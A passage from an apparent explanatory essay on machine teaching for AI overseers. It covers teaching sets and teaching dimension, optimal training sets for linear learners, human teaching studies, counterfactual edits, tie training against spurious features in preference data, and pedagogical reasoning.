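Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set remains NP-hard even if no input is accepted by more than three rules. A much faster greedy method repeatedly adds the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals. With m rivals, the resulting set is at most 1 + ln m times the smallest possible size, a factor of 3.7 for 15 rivals and 14.8 for a million. In the refund example, the greedy method picks 1000 first and then 0000 or 0111, which gives a set of the smallest possible size.

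An overseer can use this method without listing every rule a network might learn. The overseer writes each plausible rival rule as a short program that predicts the label from the features, and finds the programs that get every example in the planned training set right. The overseer then adds the candidate example that the largest number of these programs get wrong, and repeats the process. This takes little computing time but, like a disagreement test, covers only rivals that someone has thought of.

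Some rules have no small teaching set, even in classes that are easy to learn approximately. The usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples is its *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Goldman and Kearns consider a class that contains the rule "always yes" and, for each input, a rule that answers yes to everything except that input. Any single input can get either label, but no rule answers no to two inputs, so no pair can get every combination of labels. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

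To teach "always yes", the teacher has to show every input, because each example eliminates only the rule whose exception is that input. With 10,000 inputs there are 10,001 rules, and the teaching dimension is 10,000, the highest possible for a class of that size. An overseer faces the same problem when teaching a model never to disclose a customer's address. After a few examples, a learner in this class can be wrong about at most one input, but the overseer has to show every input to prove that there is no exception.

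The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which every rule accepts one input that no other rule accepts, so a single example is enough to teach any of them. With 1,024 rules, this class has a VC dimension of 10 and a teaching dimension of 1.

The two measures may be more closely related for the easiest rule to teach in a class. Theorists conjecture that every class of VC dimension d contains a rule with a teaching set of size roughly proportional to d, but the best proven bound grows with d². *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) shows why a simple greedy search, which adds one example at a time, is unlikely to prove the conjecture. For certain classes of rectangles with VC dimension at most 4, the search produced teaching sets that grow with the logarithm of the number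 of rules, although much smaller sets exist.

### Learners that choose one rule by optimization

So far the learner could hold any rule that fits the examples. Most machine learning algorithms instead pick one rule by minimizing a measure of error, and a teacher who knows how they pick can choose examples accordingly. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives the example of a rule under which every number above some threshold counts as a yes. If the numbers are continuous, any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many thresholds that fit, so it can't teach the rule to a learner that may hold any of them. But a support vector machine places the threshold as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, which is always the midpoint between them. Two examples at equal distances from the right threshold, one on each side, therefore teach it exactly.

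Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the teacher's task as one optimization problem inside another:

choose D to minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D)

where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the training set and θ̂ is the set of weights that the learner ends up with. The teaching risk measures how far θ̂ is from the target weights θ*, the teaching cost can be the number of examples, and η sets how much each example counts against accuracy. The inner problem belongs to the learner. For the linear learners that Liu and Zhu study, it is

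θ̂ = the θ that minimizes (sum of losses on D) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty on large ones. Ordinary training starts from D and looks for the weights, while machine teaching starts from the weights and looks for D.

Liu and Zhu solved this problem for three learners. Ridge regression predicts a number and minimizes squared error, while support vector machines and logistic regression separate two classes. These are the smallest training sets when the model has no constant term:

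| Learner | Examples for the exact weights | If λ‖θ*‖² = 5 | Examples for the boundary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 | – |
| Support vector machine | λ‖θ*‖², rounded up | 5 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖θ*‖² / 0.2785, rounded up | 18 | 1 |

With a constant term, which lets the boundary lie anywhere, ridge regression and the two boundary-only cases need two examples. None of these results depends on the number of features. The penalty matters because it pulls the weights towards zero. In the two classifiers, a single example can counter that pull only by a limited amount, so the teacher repeats the same example. In ridge regression, an example's pull has no limit, so one example with an exaggerated answer is enough without a constant term.

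For the support vector machine with a constant term, Liu and Zhu's teaching set consists of copies of one positive and one negative example whose difference is parallel to the target weights. If all the weight should go on f1, the fault, the two examples must differ only in f1, which makes them a minimal pair. Trained on 1000 (refund) and 0000 (no refund) with a weak penalty, the machine bases its answers entirely on the fault. Trained on 1111 and 0000, it weights all four features equally and grants any request that has at least three of them, so it refunds a polite customer whose kettle works (0111) and refuses a rude customer whose kettle is broken (1000).

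These small sets require exact knowledge of the learner. Zhu and colleagues show what a mistake does to ridge regression with a single weight, where the right rule is y = x and θ* is therefore 1. From one example (x, y), the learner computes

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

A teacher who believes λ is 1 shows x = 1 with y = 2, inflating the label to offset the penalty, and expects the learner to get θ̂ = 2/2 = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner gets 2/3. A correctly labelled but extreme example is less sensitive to this mistake. With x = 10 and y = 10, the learner gets 0.99 if λ is 1 and 0.98 if it is 2.

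To teach a support vector machine, the teacher has to know the loss function and the regularization weight λ. For a learner trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch, Zhu and colleagues say the teacher needs to know the starting weights, the loss function and the learning rate. If the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples can teach a ridge regression learner the target model exactly, though the teacher can narrow down λ by asking the learner for predictions between lessons.

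The developers of a large network usually know all of these settings, but they still can't solve the teacher's problem. No formula gives the final weights for a training set, so checking each candidate set takes a training run, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 examples from 1,000. No one knows the target weights of a network that grants refunds for the right reason, either. Zhu and colleagues allow the teacher to measure risk by errors on an evaluation set instead, and disagreement tests could serve as that set. Even then, the result holds for only one learner. A single training set generally can't teach different learners perfectly, so the best set for this year's model may not be the best for the next.

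### How people choose examples

Overseers who pick examples by hand may not pick the ones the theory recommends. In Khan, Zhu and Mutlu's *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), 31 people taught a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They first arranged photographs of objects from least to most graspable and labelled each one. They then showed the robot as few of the photographs as they felt necessary. The robot followed their movements with its gaze but did not learn. For a threshold on a scale, the smallest teaching set is the two objects closest to the boundary, one on each side. Nobody started with that pair. Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least, and the average lesson had about eight examples.

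Khan and colleagues argue that this makes sense if the teacher thinks the learner is also considering irrelevant features, such as colour or weight. They assume that every feature runs from 0 to 1, that the true boundary is at ½ on the relevant one, and that the learner picks at random among all the single-feature thresholds that fit. If the positive example is at a on the relevant feature and the negative one at 1 − a, the expected error is lowest when

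a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

where c is the sum of the differences between the two examples on the irrelevant features. With ten features and randomly varying irrelevant ones, c averages 3 and the best a is 0.94, close to the extreme. A wide gap on the relevant feature leaves more thresholds on that feature, which makes the learner more likely to pick one of them.

If the two examples match on every irrelevant feature, c is 0 and the formula gives a = ½, which is exactly the boundary. Near-boundary pairs are therefore better for an overseer who can control the irrelevant features, while clear cases are a sensible start for one who can't. The model supports this advice only for a learner that treats all features alike, and neural networks are biased toward some features over others.

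People also have trouble with conjunctions. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Three of the six features were relevant, so five examples would have been enough. Twenty-two people began with a house, but only two ever changed all the irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as possible. Six people gave enough examples to settle the rule.

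Instructions help people teach better. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014), Cakmak and Thomaz had 160 people teach categories of cartoon faces. Half the people got Goldman and Kearns's procedure in everyday words: show one face that belongs to the category, change everything that doesn't matter, and then change the properties that matter one at a time.

| | Without instructions | With instructions |
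|---|---|---|
| Settled the rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Settled it with the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Learner's accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Of the 80 people given instructions, 57 reported no problems, although only 17 had followed the instructions perfectly. All the complaints about following the instructions concerned the negative examples, where people had to restore one feature before changing the next and lost track of what they had covered. An overseer should therefore use a program to check whether a hand-made set is complete, instead of asking the person who made it.

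Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested whether people can learn to give better training signals. Twenty novices set rewards for eight given combinations of a robot arm's position and movement, the fewest from which the robot could learn its task. Ten of them practised with the ideal reward displayed beside their own. Afterwards their rewards were 83% closer to the ideal on the practised task and 64% closer on a new one, while the other ten did not improve significantly. The robot's errors fell by 89% on the practised task and by 70% on the new one, though the second fall was not statistically significant. Because the researchers supplied the combinations, the study does not show whether people can learn to choose good examples themselves.

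A more direct remedy is to divide the work between the person and the learner. In their 2011 study, Cakmak and Thomaz asked people only for the two positive examples that differ in every irrelevant feature. The learner then produced the minimal pairs itself and asked for their labels whenever the person pressed a button. All ten people in this group settled the rule with the fewest possible examples or close to it. An overseer can do the same with a program that makes copies of an accepted input, reverses one listed feature in each and asks a person to label them.

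## Choosing examples for neural networks

Two well-chosen requests are enough to identify the refund policy for a learner that considers only lists of required features, but a neural network can follow far too many rules for anyone to compute an exact teaching set. An overseer can instead supply many examples in which the intended and spurious features would lead to different answers, so that a model relying on the spurious feature keeps making errors during training. The overseer can create such examples by editing existing ones or, in preference training, by adding pairs of responses that differ only in ways that don't matter.

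### Edits that flip the label

In *counterfactual editing*, an annotator changes an input just enough to make the opposite label correct. In the shop's data, an annotator might change "the kettle arrived with a cracked lid" to "the kettle arrived in perfect condition", which changes the label from refund to no refund. The customer's manners, the message length and the weekday stay the same. If annotators edit every request this way, half the polite customers get a refund and so do half the rude ones, so politeness no longer predicts the label. Each original and its edited copy form a minimal pair, as in exact teaching, but the data set now contains thousands of these pairs.

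Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton made the approach well known in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They had crowd workers edit film reviews to reverse the sentiment. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found that edits that touch only a few features can teach a model to ignore other valid ones. Suppose every positive review calls the film "brilliant" and recommends it to friends, while every negative review calls it "dull" and warns friends off. An annotator who reverses each review's sentiment with the smallest possible edit swaps only the adjective. In the combined data, the adjective always matches the label, but the recommendation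 or warning matches it only half the time. A linear classifier fitted by least squares then puts all its weight on the adjective, so it can't classify a review that only says "tell all your friends to see this".

The edits don't distinguish the recommendation from message length, because both stay the same while the label changes. To avoid marking valid reasons as irrelevant, annotators have to reverse all of them in each edited copy, even when changing one would be enough to flip the label. That takes more work, and longer edits are more likely to change something else by accident.

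Since 2025, researchers have used language models to do much of the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) works with pairs of sentences whose label says whether the second follows from the first. It prompts a language model to edit the first sentence minimally so that a chosen label becomes right, without changing the second. The same second sentence then appears with different labels, so training penalizes a classifier that relies only on that sentence. *SALAD* (2025) combines label-flipping edits with rewritten copies that keep the label, and trains the classifier to treat only the rewritten copies as similar to the original. *CoBA* (2025) targets several spurious correlations at once, including gender bias. These methods reduce the human work of editing, but a model told to edit minimally can leave valid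 reasons for a label untouched, as a person can.

Edits can also create new correlations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the technique to reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses and then supply the reward for training another model. A language model improves a rejected answer, or degrades a preferred one, on a single attribute that matters. But an improvement can also change other attributes, as when adding a missing step to an explanation makes it longer. The method therefore adds neutral pairs, labeled as ties, to train the reward model to ignore such side effects.

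### Why more preference data doesn't help

Neutral pairs matter because ordinary preference data can give a spurious feature weight even if no judge ever responds to it. In the simplified model from the first section, that weight is

w = (2/β) · (a·mₛ − r·mᵢ) / (a·b − r²)

where mᵢ and mₛ are the winners' average leads on the intended and spurious features, a and b the average squared differences, and r the average product of the two differences.

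For example, suppose a judge compares answers only on quality and picks the better one 60% of the time, however large the quality gap (the numbers here are invented). The better answer leads by one point in half the pairs and by three points in the other half. Whatever the gap, it is 100 words longer in 90% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. With β = 1 and length counted in hundreds of words, the formula gives length a weight of 0.13 and quality a weight of 0.12. The model therefore prefers an answer that is one point worse and 100 words longer.

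Length gets this weight because it helps the model fit the judge's choices. The model's score is a weighted sum, so a three-point lead in quality must count three times as much as a one-point lead, but the judge is equally reliable on both. The difference in length is always the same, which helps the model match that constant reliability. If the judge's reliability instead rose with the quality gap along a logistic curve, as in the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, quality alone would fit the choices exactly and length would get no weight.

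Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows exact cancellations like that one. This exception limits the theorem's reach because it includes a common model of human judgment. Overseers need to know whether the spurious feature still helps predict the judge's choices once the model has made the best use it can of the intended features. It often will, because a model can measure an answer's length exactly but its quality only roughly.

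The spurious weight does no harm as long as the correlation persists. If the correlation disappears, the weight adds noise to the model's choices, and if it reverses, the weight makes the model favour worse responses. Moya and colleagues split the resulting loss in performance into a part due to the finite sample, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part due to the difference between training and deployment, which stays the same size however many pairs the overseer collects. In their test on linear models with up to 50,000 pairs, accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off just below chance.

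Balancing the data so that winners and losers are equally long on average makes mₛ zero, but the weight on length can still be nonzero because the term r·mᵢ remains. If the winners are longer when they are much better than the losers and shorter when they are only slightly better, r is positive and the model learns to penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which cancels the average difference in style, acknowledges that style can still gain weight through its correlation with content. It relies on limiting the amount of training to keep this effect small.

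Data pipelines can also introduce such correlations. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference pairs written by the same two models, so any consistent difference in their styles can correlate with the preference. These pairs gave the trained model more signals to exploit than pairs from a pool of models ranked by a judge. The trained model got better at separating preferred from rejected responses in training, but its performance did not improve as much.

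### Pairs of equally good responses

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*. The overseer collects pairs of equally good responses, picks a winner in each by coin toss, and mixes these pairs with the ordinary preference pairs. The training method stays the same, which in their experiments is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

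To see why random labels help, take two equally good responses A and B that match on the intended features, where A has more of a spurious feature by an amount d. Only the spurious weight w can separate their scores, so the score gap is m = β·w·d. The model treats the probability that A wins as σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its loss is −log σ(m) if the label names A and −log σ(−m) if it names B. Since each label is equally likely, the average loss is

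L(m) = −½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This equals 0.69 when m is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 or −1, and 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. The loss is therefore lowest when the model is indifferent between the two responses. Its slope is

dL/dm = ½ · [σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ · tanh(m/2)

If m is 2, a label naming A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.12, because the model already gave A a probability of 0.88. A label naming B pushes the gap down with a force of 0.88. The two labels are equally common, so the average push is 0.38 downwards. Since m = β·w·d, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is (β·d/2)·tanh(m/2). Training therefore moves w towards zero from either side, and the push vanishes when w reaches zero. The tied pair doesn't directly push on the intended weights because the two responses don't differ on those features.

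Ordinary pairs still pull w away from zero, so the final weight is a compromise. With t ties for every ordinary pair and an average squared difference of s on the spurious feature within the ties, the formula becomes

w = (2/β) · (a·mₛ − r·mᵢ) / (a·(b + t·s) − r²)

The ties add only to the denominator, so they always shrink w. In the example of the judge and the long answers, they have this effect:

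| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 25% ties, 100 words apart | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 25% ties, 200 words apart | 0.15 | 0.04 |

With ties, the model prefers the better answer in every pair, even when it is shorter. The weight on quality rises towards 0.16, the value it would have if the model had no access to length. Doubling the difference in length quadruples s, so ties between answers of very different lengths have a much larger effect than ties between answers of similar length.

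With several spurious features, the theorem needs an extra condition that excludes sets of ties that would strengthen the overall pull towards those features. In the simplest case, if a share α of the pairs are ordinary, the ties shrink the spurious weights to at most

α·b / (α·b + (1 − α)·s)

of their former size. If s is five times b, a training set with 25% ties reduces them to 37.5% or less. Moya and colleagues' linear models closely followed this curve.

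The labels have to be balanced. If annotators always pick the longer response when they see no difference, the ties add to mₛ and make the problem worse. The two responses don't have to be exactly equal in quality. In linear models, small random differences in quality barely weakened the effect, as long as the spurious features varied much more.

### What ties did in experiments

The formulas assume small score differences, which is realistic if judges often disagree. When the labels are perfectly consistent, training can keep increasing the differences until the approximation fails. The evidence for such cases comes from experiments on networks.

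The neural network had to rank items by a hidden quality. Its inputs mixed ten intended features with eleven spurious ones through a fixed random network, so neither kind was directly available to it. When trained only on ordinary pairs, it scored about 25% under reversed correlations, however many pairs were used. Moya and colleagues made ties by pairing an item with a copy whose spurious features were reversed. When ties made up 25% of the training set, accuracy under reversed correlations rose to about 70%. This improvement appeared only with a fairly large training set, and accuracy reached 70% at around 32,000 pairs.

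The model still relied substantially on the spurious features. The difference in accuracy between pairs where those features agreed with quality and pairs where they conflicted with it fell from about 70 percentage points to 45. The task was also unusually hard, because one spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than any intended feature did, and so predicted the training labels very well.

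In the hotel task from the first section, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned from 5,000 ordinary pairs. A hotel's true merit depended on its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other details, including lobby size and number of employees, were irrelevant. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal merit. In "high-contrast" ties, one hotel had the most favourable values for all seven irrelevant details and the other had the least favourable. In "low-contrast" ties, these details still followed merit, so they hardly differed between the two hotels. Ties made up 30% of each mixed training set. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

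| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With 10% of the ties high-contrast | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| With 25% of the ties high-contrast | 89.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| With high-contrast ties only | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The models trained with ties saw more data than the first model, but that can't explain the whole gain. Low-contrast and high-contrast ties added the same number of pairs, but accuracy under the reversed correlation differed by almost 10 points between the two.

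The last row may overstate the improvement. A model that ignored the seven details should do about equally well whether their correlation with merit is absent or reversed. This one did better when it was reversed, which suggests that training may have gone too far and taught it to slightly penalize large lobbies and new buildings. If so, 82.9% is a better measure of the improvement than 86.7%.

A separate set of runs varied the number of ties. Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when they made up half of the training set. The first 10% of ties added 11.4 points. Results also varied less between runs as the share of ties grew. Even a few ties should therefore help noticeably, at least on a task this controlled.

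### Choosing ties under a budget

Some ties are worth much more than others. The slope of the loss on a tied pair is zero when m is zero, so a tie does nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to pick a small set of ties from a larger pool:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs alone.
2. Make candidate ties by copying winning responses and changing only details that don't matter.
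3. Compute the trained model's score gap m for each candidate.
4. Keep the candidates with the largest gaps in either direction, and assign each a winner by tossing a coin.
5. Train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

For score-based models that weigh fixed features, the expected reduction in spurious reliance is provably proportional to m·tanh(m/2), which grows with the size of the gap. The proof assumes that the spurious differences in the pool follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary data. Individual ties can depart from this average, and a few increase the reliance. A more elaborate method estimates each tie's effect from the slope and curvature of the loss, but it did no better on the language-model tasks than ranking ties by gap.

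The language-model experiments again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a new version of the hotel task, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy under a reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones, and 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, but in 95% of the training pairs the safe response had more blue-diamond emojis inserted into it. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. With 500 ties, selection raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 59.3% to 68.4%.

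Choosing examples this way requires one additional training run and scoring every candidate. It also slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. In the linear models, that accuracy fell from 86.0% without ties to 84.2% with the whole pool, as expected when a model stops using a feature that did predict the answer.

The researchers also tested the linear models and neural networks on data without any correlation, to check for overshooting. In the linear models, 100 selected ties raised accuracy on these data from 71.0% to 80.2%, so the ties had removed much of the reliance on the shortcut instead of just reversing it. Overseers who use ties should include this test.

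These experiments show how to choose examples from a pool, but not how to build the pool. The researchers knew which hotel details were irrelevant and could swap them without affecting quality. An overseer working with real answers first needs a reliable way to change a response without changing its quality.

### Ties or pairs aimed at one feature

An overseer who already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can choose examples to counter it. For example, to counter a preference for long answers, they can collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better and label it as the winner. Unlike ties, such pairs also teach the model to value quality.

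Pairs that name the short answer as the winner also push harder than tied pairs, particularly when the spurious preference is weak. If the model scores the long answer 0.2 higher, a pair that names the short answer as the winner pushes against this gap with a force of 0.55. A tied pair, entered once with each label, gives a net push of only 0.10. At a gap of 3, the forces are 0.95 and 0.91, although the tie takes two training entries.

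Aimed pairs, however, keep training the model against length even after it has stopped preferring long answers, so too many of them can teach it to dislike long answers. Ties stop changing the model's preference once it is indifferent. They also work on features nobody has named, as long as those features vary within the tied pairs. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* presents this as a major advantage, since a model could be tracking more features than anyone can list. The argument follows from the theory, but the language-model experiments tested only features the researchers had varied on purpose.

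A sensible plan is to use a limited number of aimed pairs against any feature that a disagreement test has exposed, and varied ties against the rest. The post suggests creating varied ties by asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. Annotators can also mark two responses as equally good. According to the post, some companies probably already collect such judgments but leave them out of training.

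### When the judge can't recognize equal quality

This approach depends on a judge who can recognize when two responses are equally good. It can tolerate random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a judge treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality. This judge will call two answers equal when one is a point worse and 100 words longer. Training on that pair with balanced labels pushes the gap between their scores to zero, so the model learns the judge's bias of counting 100 extra words as one point of quality.

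If the judge sees only appearances, the "equal" pairs will look equally good but may differ in real quality. Training on them then reduces the weight the model gives to real quality, as it would for a spurious feature. Tie training therefore can't correct for a judge who can be fooled by a polished but wrong answer. A more careful judge, with more time or better tools, can supply ties that reduce the model's reliance on polish, but only as far as that judge can tell polish from quality.

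The overseer must also consider every valid reason when judging quality. If annotators call two answers equal because both are correct, although one is kinder, the model learns from the ties that kindness doesn't matter. Similarly, a model trained on minimally edited film reviews learns to ignore the recommendations that the edits leave in place.

When two responses are nearly equal in quality, labeling one as preferred by coin toss keeps the overseer's biases out of the label. The overseer could instead look harder and train on whichever response seems slightly better, but the closer the two are, the less this teaches the model about quality and the more easily a spurious feature can sway the decision. For example, an overseer who slightly favors length will tend to pick the longer answer, which increases the weight the model puts on length. With a coin toss, this bias can enter only through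 the choice of which pairs to call equal.

One kind of neutral pair requires hardly any judgment of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labeled a tie, however much the answers differ in length, style or accuracy on the original question. This works only if the reward model takes the question into account. Otherwise, training on these pairs would reduce the weight it gives to accuracy as well as length.

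## Learners that assume the examples were chosen to teach

So far the learner has treated each example only as a fact, such as that one request led to a refund and another did not. People usually infer more from an example. If a manager picks a case to explain the refund policy to a new clerk, the clerk assumes the manager had a reason for picking it and draws a stronger conclusion than the label alone would justify. If the manager in fact grabbed the nearest file, that conclusion may be wrong.

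### Where the examples come from

How much a learner should conclude from examples depends on how they were chosen. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes three ways of choosing them. In *weak sampling*, someone picks cases without regard to the rule and then labels them correctly. In *strong sampling*, someone draws cases at random from those the rule covers. In *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher who knows the rule chooses the cases that will best lead the learner to it.

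Suppose one rule covers 10 cases and a broader one covers the same 10 and 30 more. The learner sees three positive examples, all from the 10. Under weak sampling, both rules predict these labels equally well, so the examples favour neither and the ratio is 1. Under strong sampling, each example had a 1 in 10 chance of turning up if the narrow rule is right and a 1 in 40 chance if the broad one is. Three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by

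(1/10)³ / (1/40)³ = 4³ = 64 to 1

Psychologists call this preference for the narrower rule the *size principle*. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the list Austin, Dallas, Houston. All three are US cities, but it would be an odd coincidence if three randomly chosen US cities were all in Texas.

The ratio is reliable only if the learner is right about how the examples were chosen. In the shop's data, every granted request was 1111 (faulty item, polite customer, short message, weekday). The rule that requires all four features covers one of the 16 possible requests, and "faulty" covers eight. A learner that assumed strong sampling would therefore favour the four-feature rule by 8 to 1 after one granted request and by 512 to 1 after three, even though the requests were not drawn evenly from everything the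 policy covers.

### Reasoning about the teacher

Shafto and colleagues describe pedagogical sampling with two equations, where h is a rule and d the examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would make the learner believe the right rule. For each rule, the learner multiplies the probability that a helpful teacher would show these examples by P(h), its prior belief in the rule. The setting α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule. At α = 1, which the paper uses for all its results, the teacher picks examples in proportion to how strongly they would make the learner believe the right rule.

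Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a literal learner, which eliminates only rules that contradict the labels, and then alternate between the equations until the values stop changing.

A learner considers three refund policies equally likely: "faulty", "polite" and "both". It sees one granted request, from a polite customer with a faulty item (11). We assume that the teacher can show only one request and that it has to be a granted one.

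1. A literal learner finds that 11 fits all three rules, so each gets 1/3.
2. A teacher of "faulty" could have shown 11 or a rude customer with a faulty item (10). The literal learner would have been certain of "faulty" after 10, but gives it only 1/3 after 11. Choosing in proportion, this teacher shows 11 with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The same goes for a teacher of "polite". A teacher of "both" has to show 11, because the rule grants nothing else.
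3. A learner who knows this gives "both" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
4. A teacher who expects this learner has even less reason to show 11 for "faulty", since it now earns that rule only 1/6. The probability falls to (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 1/7, and the learner's belief in "both" rises to 1 / (1 + 1/7 + 1/7) = 7/9.

| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that a teacher of "faulty" shows 11 | Belief in "both" | Belief in "faulty" |
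|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal learner) | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/7 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1/31 | 31/33 | 1/33 |

With more rounds, the belief in "both" approaches certainty. The result depends heavily on what else the teacher could have shown. If the teacher could also show refused requests, a teacher of "both" would have better options than 11, and the belief in "both" after one round would be only 13/33, or 39%.

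People reason roughly like this in simple games. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Students in the teacher's role labelled points as inside or outside the rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points lay in the corners and 97% of their outside points lay close to the edge, as the model predicts. Students who guessed the rectangle from two inside points drew it with those points in its corners if they believed a teacher had picked them, but not if they had picked the points themselves. A learner who doesn't rely on trusting a teacher needs six particular points to be certain of a rectangle.

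Learners who saw one inside point and one outside point were expected to place the inside point in a corner, but only those who had already played the teacher tended to do so. Practice in choosing examples may help people interpret them.

### Accidents that look deliberate

Suppose the policy is "faulty" and the manager picks 11 without thinking about manners. A literal learner assigns the right rule a probability of 1/3, while a learner two rounds into the reasoning assigns it 1/9. Repetition makes the error worse. If a learner one round into the reasoning treats each example as a separate choice, every 11 favours "both" over "faulty" by 4 to 1. The odds reach 64 to 1 after three such examples and over a million to one after ten, while the literal learner's odds stay even.

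A disagreement test can reveal this failure. The learner's rule is too narrow, so the learner correctly refuses the polite customer whose kettle works but wrongly refuses the rude customer whose kettle is broken. A learner that had learned to go by politeness alone would get both wrong.

Shafto and colleagues deliberately led some people to mistake random examples for ones a teacher had chosen. They first asked 28 people to choose three lines, out of 27 of varying length, to teach someone which lengths a category contains. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line. Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated whether new ones belonged to the category. Some saw lines a teacher had chosen and others saw random lines. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were random. People generalized less broadly when they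 believed a teacher had chosen the lines, and those who believed this about random lines generalized most narrowly. Random lines tend to cluster around the middle lengths, and these people apparently took the absence of very short and very long lines as a sign that the category excluded them.

The opposite mistake, taking a teacher's examples as accidental, does less damage. Call a source of examples *careless* if it ignores the learner and *helpful* if it picks the best examples for a literal learner. A literal learner, in this argument, is one that draws the best conclusions it can from a careless source. If we score each pairing by how well the learner ends up doing, then

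helpful source, literal learner ≥ careless source, literal learner ≥ careless source, trusting learner

The left inequality holds because the helpful source has picked the examples that suit the literal learner best, and the right one holds because no learner does better with careless examples than the literal one. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan made this argument in 2019 for any situation in which both sides want the same result. It favours having overseers choose examples as carefully as a teacher would, but using a learner that doesn't assume they did. The left inequality can fail if the overseer misjudges the learner, as many of the people teaching Cakmak and Thomaz's robot did. A trusting learner with a helpful source may also do better than any of these combinations, so the literal reading is the cautious choice but not always the best one.

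### What children infer from a demonstration

A learner that trusts its teacher also draws conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that a toy lights up, and that an adult who knew about the light would demonstrate it 90% of the time (both numbers are invented). If the adult demonstrates only a squeak, the chance of a light falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. If the adult found the squeak by accident, the chance stays at 50%.

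In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. The toy squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. One group watched an adult announce how the toy worked and make it squeak. For a second group, the adult did the same but then broke off, supposedly to go and write something down. For a third, the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then played alone with the toy.

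| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

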